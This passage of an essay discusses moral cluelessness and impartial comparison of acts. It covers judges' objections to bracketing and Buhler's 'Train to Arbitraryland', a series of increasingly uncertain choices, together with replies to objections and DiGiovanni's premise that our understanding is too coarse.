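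The judges worried that bracketing might not guide action in practice. Giving to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and someone who sees this again can't say how the effects balance. DiGiovanni thought the essay was right to consider where our reasons come from before considering what follows, but he wanted more discussion of moments in a person's life as the basic unit.

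### Where understanding becomes too coarse

The empirical premise needs a line between understanding that is good enough for comparing acts and understanding that is too coarse. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) looks for this line by imagining a train whose stations are choices, each a little less certain than the one before. An early station is the choice of whether to press a button guaranteed to wipe out humanity. If extinction would be bad overall, nobody should press it, so some impartial comparisons are possible. Later stations involve stopping a hostile superintelligence, then stopping a group of bioengineers planning a pandemic, and eventually trying to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

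The verdict is harder to reach because a failed attack might leave humanity better prepared, much as putting out small fires can make later forest fires worse. This possibility hardly matters for the superintelligence, which would probably succeed, but it matters more when the attackers would probably fail. Passengers must get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but nobody tells them where that happens. Buhler's more cautious character gets off well before the first realistic choice and admits she isn't sure which station she is at.

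A reader objected that the extinction button is an easy case only because its description includes its long-term consequences. If the label on the button might be false, the comparison is no longer obvious. Buhler replied with the example of the superintelligence, which is likely but not certain to succeed.

In answer to a similar objection, DiGiovanni says that our understanding is too coarse to compare two acts when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test has no sharp boundary, but that isn't a serious flaw, since few useful distinctions have one. However, his empirical premise is that our understanding is too coarse in every real choice. A single real act that is clearly better than another, all consequences considered, would refute that premise, though Buhler doesn't claim to have found one.
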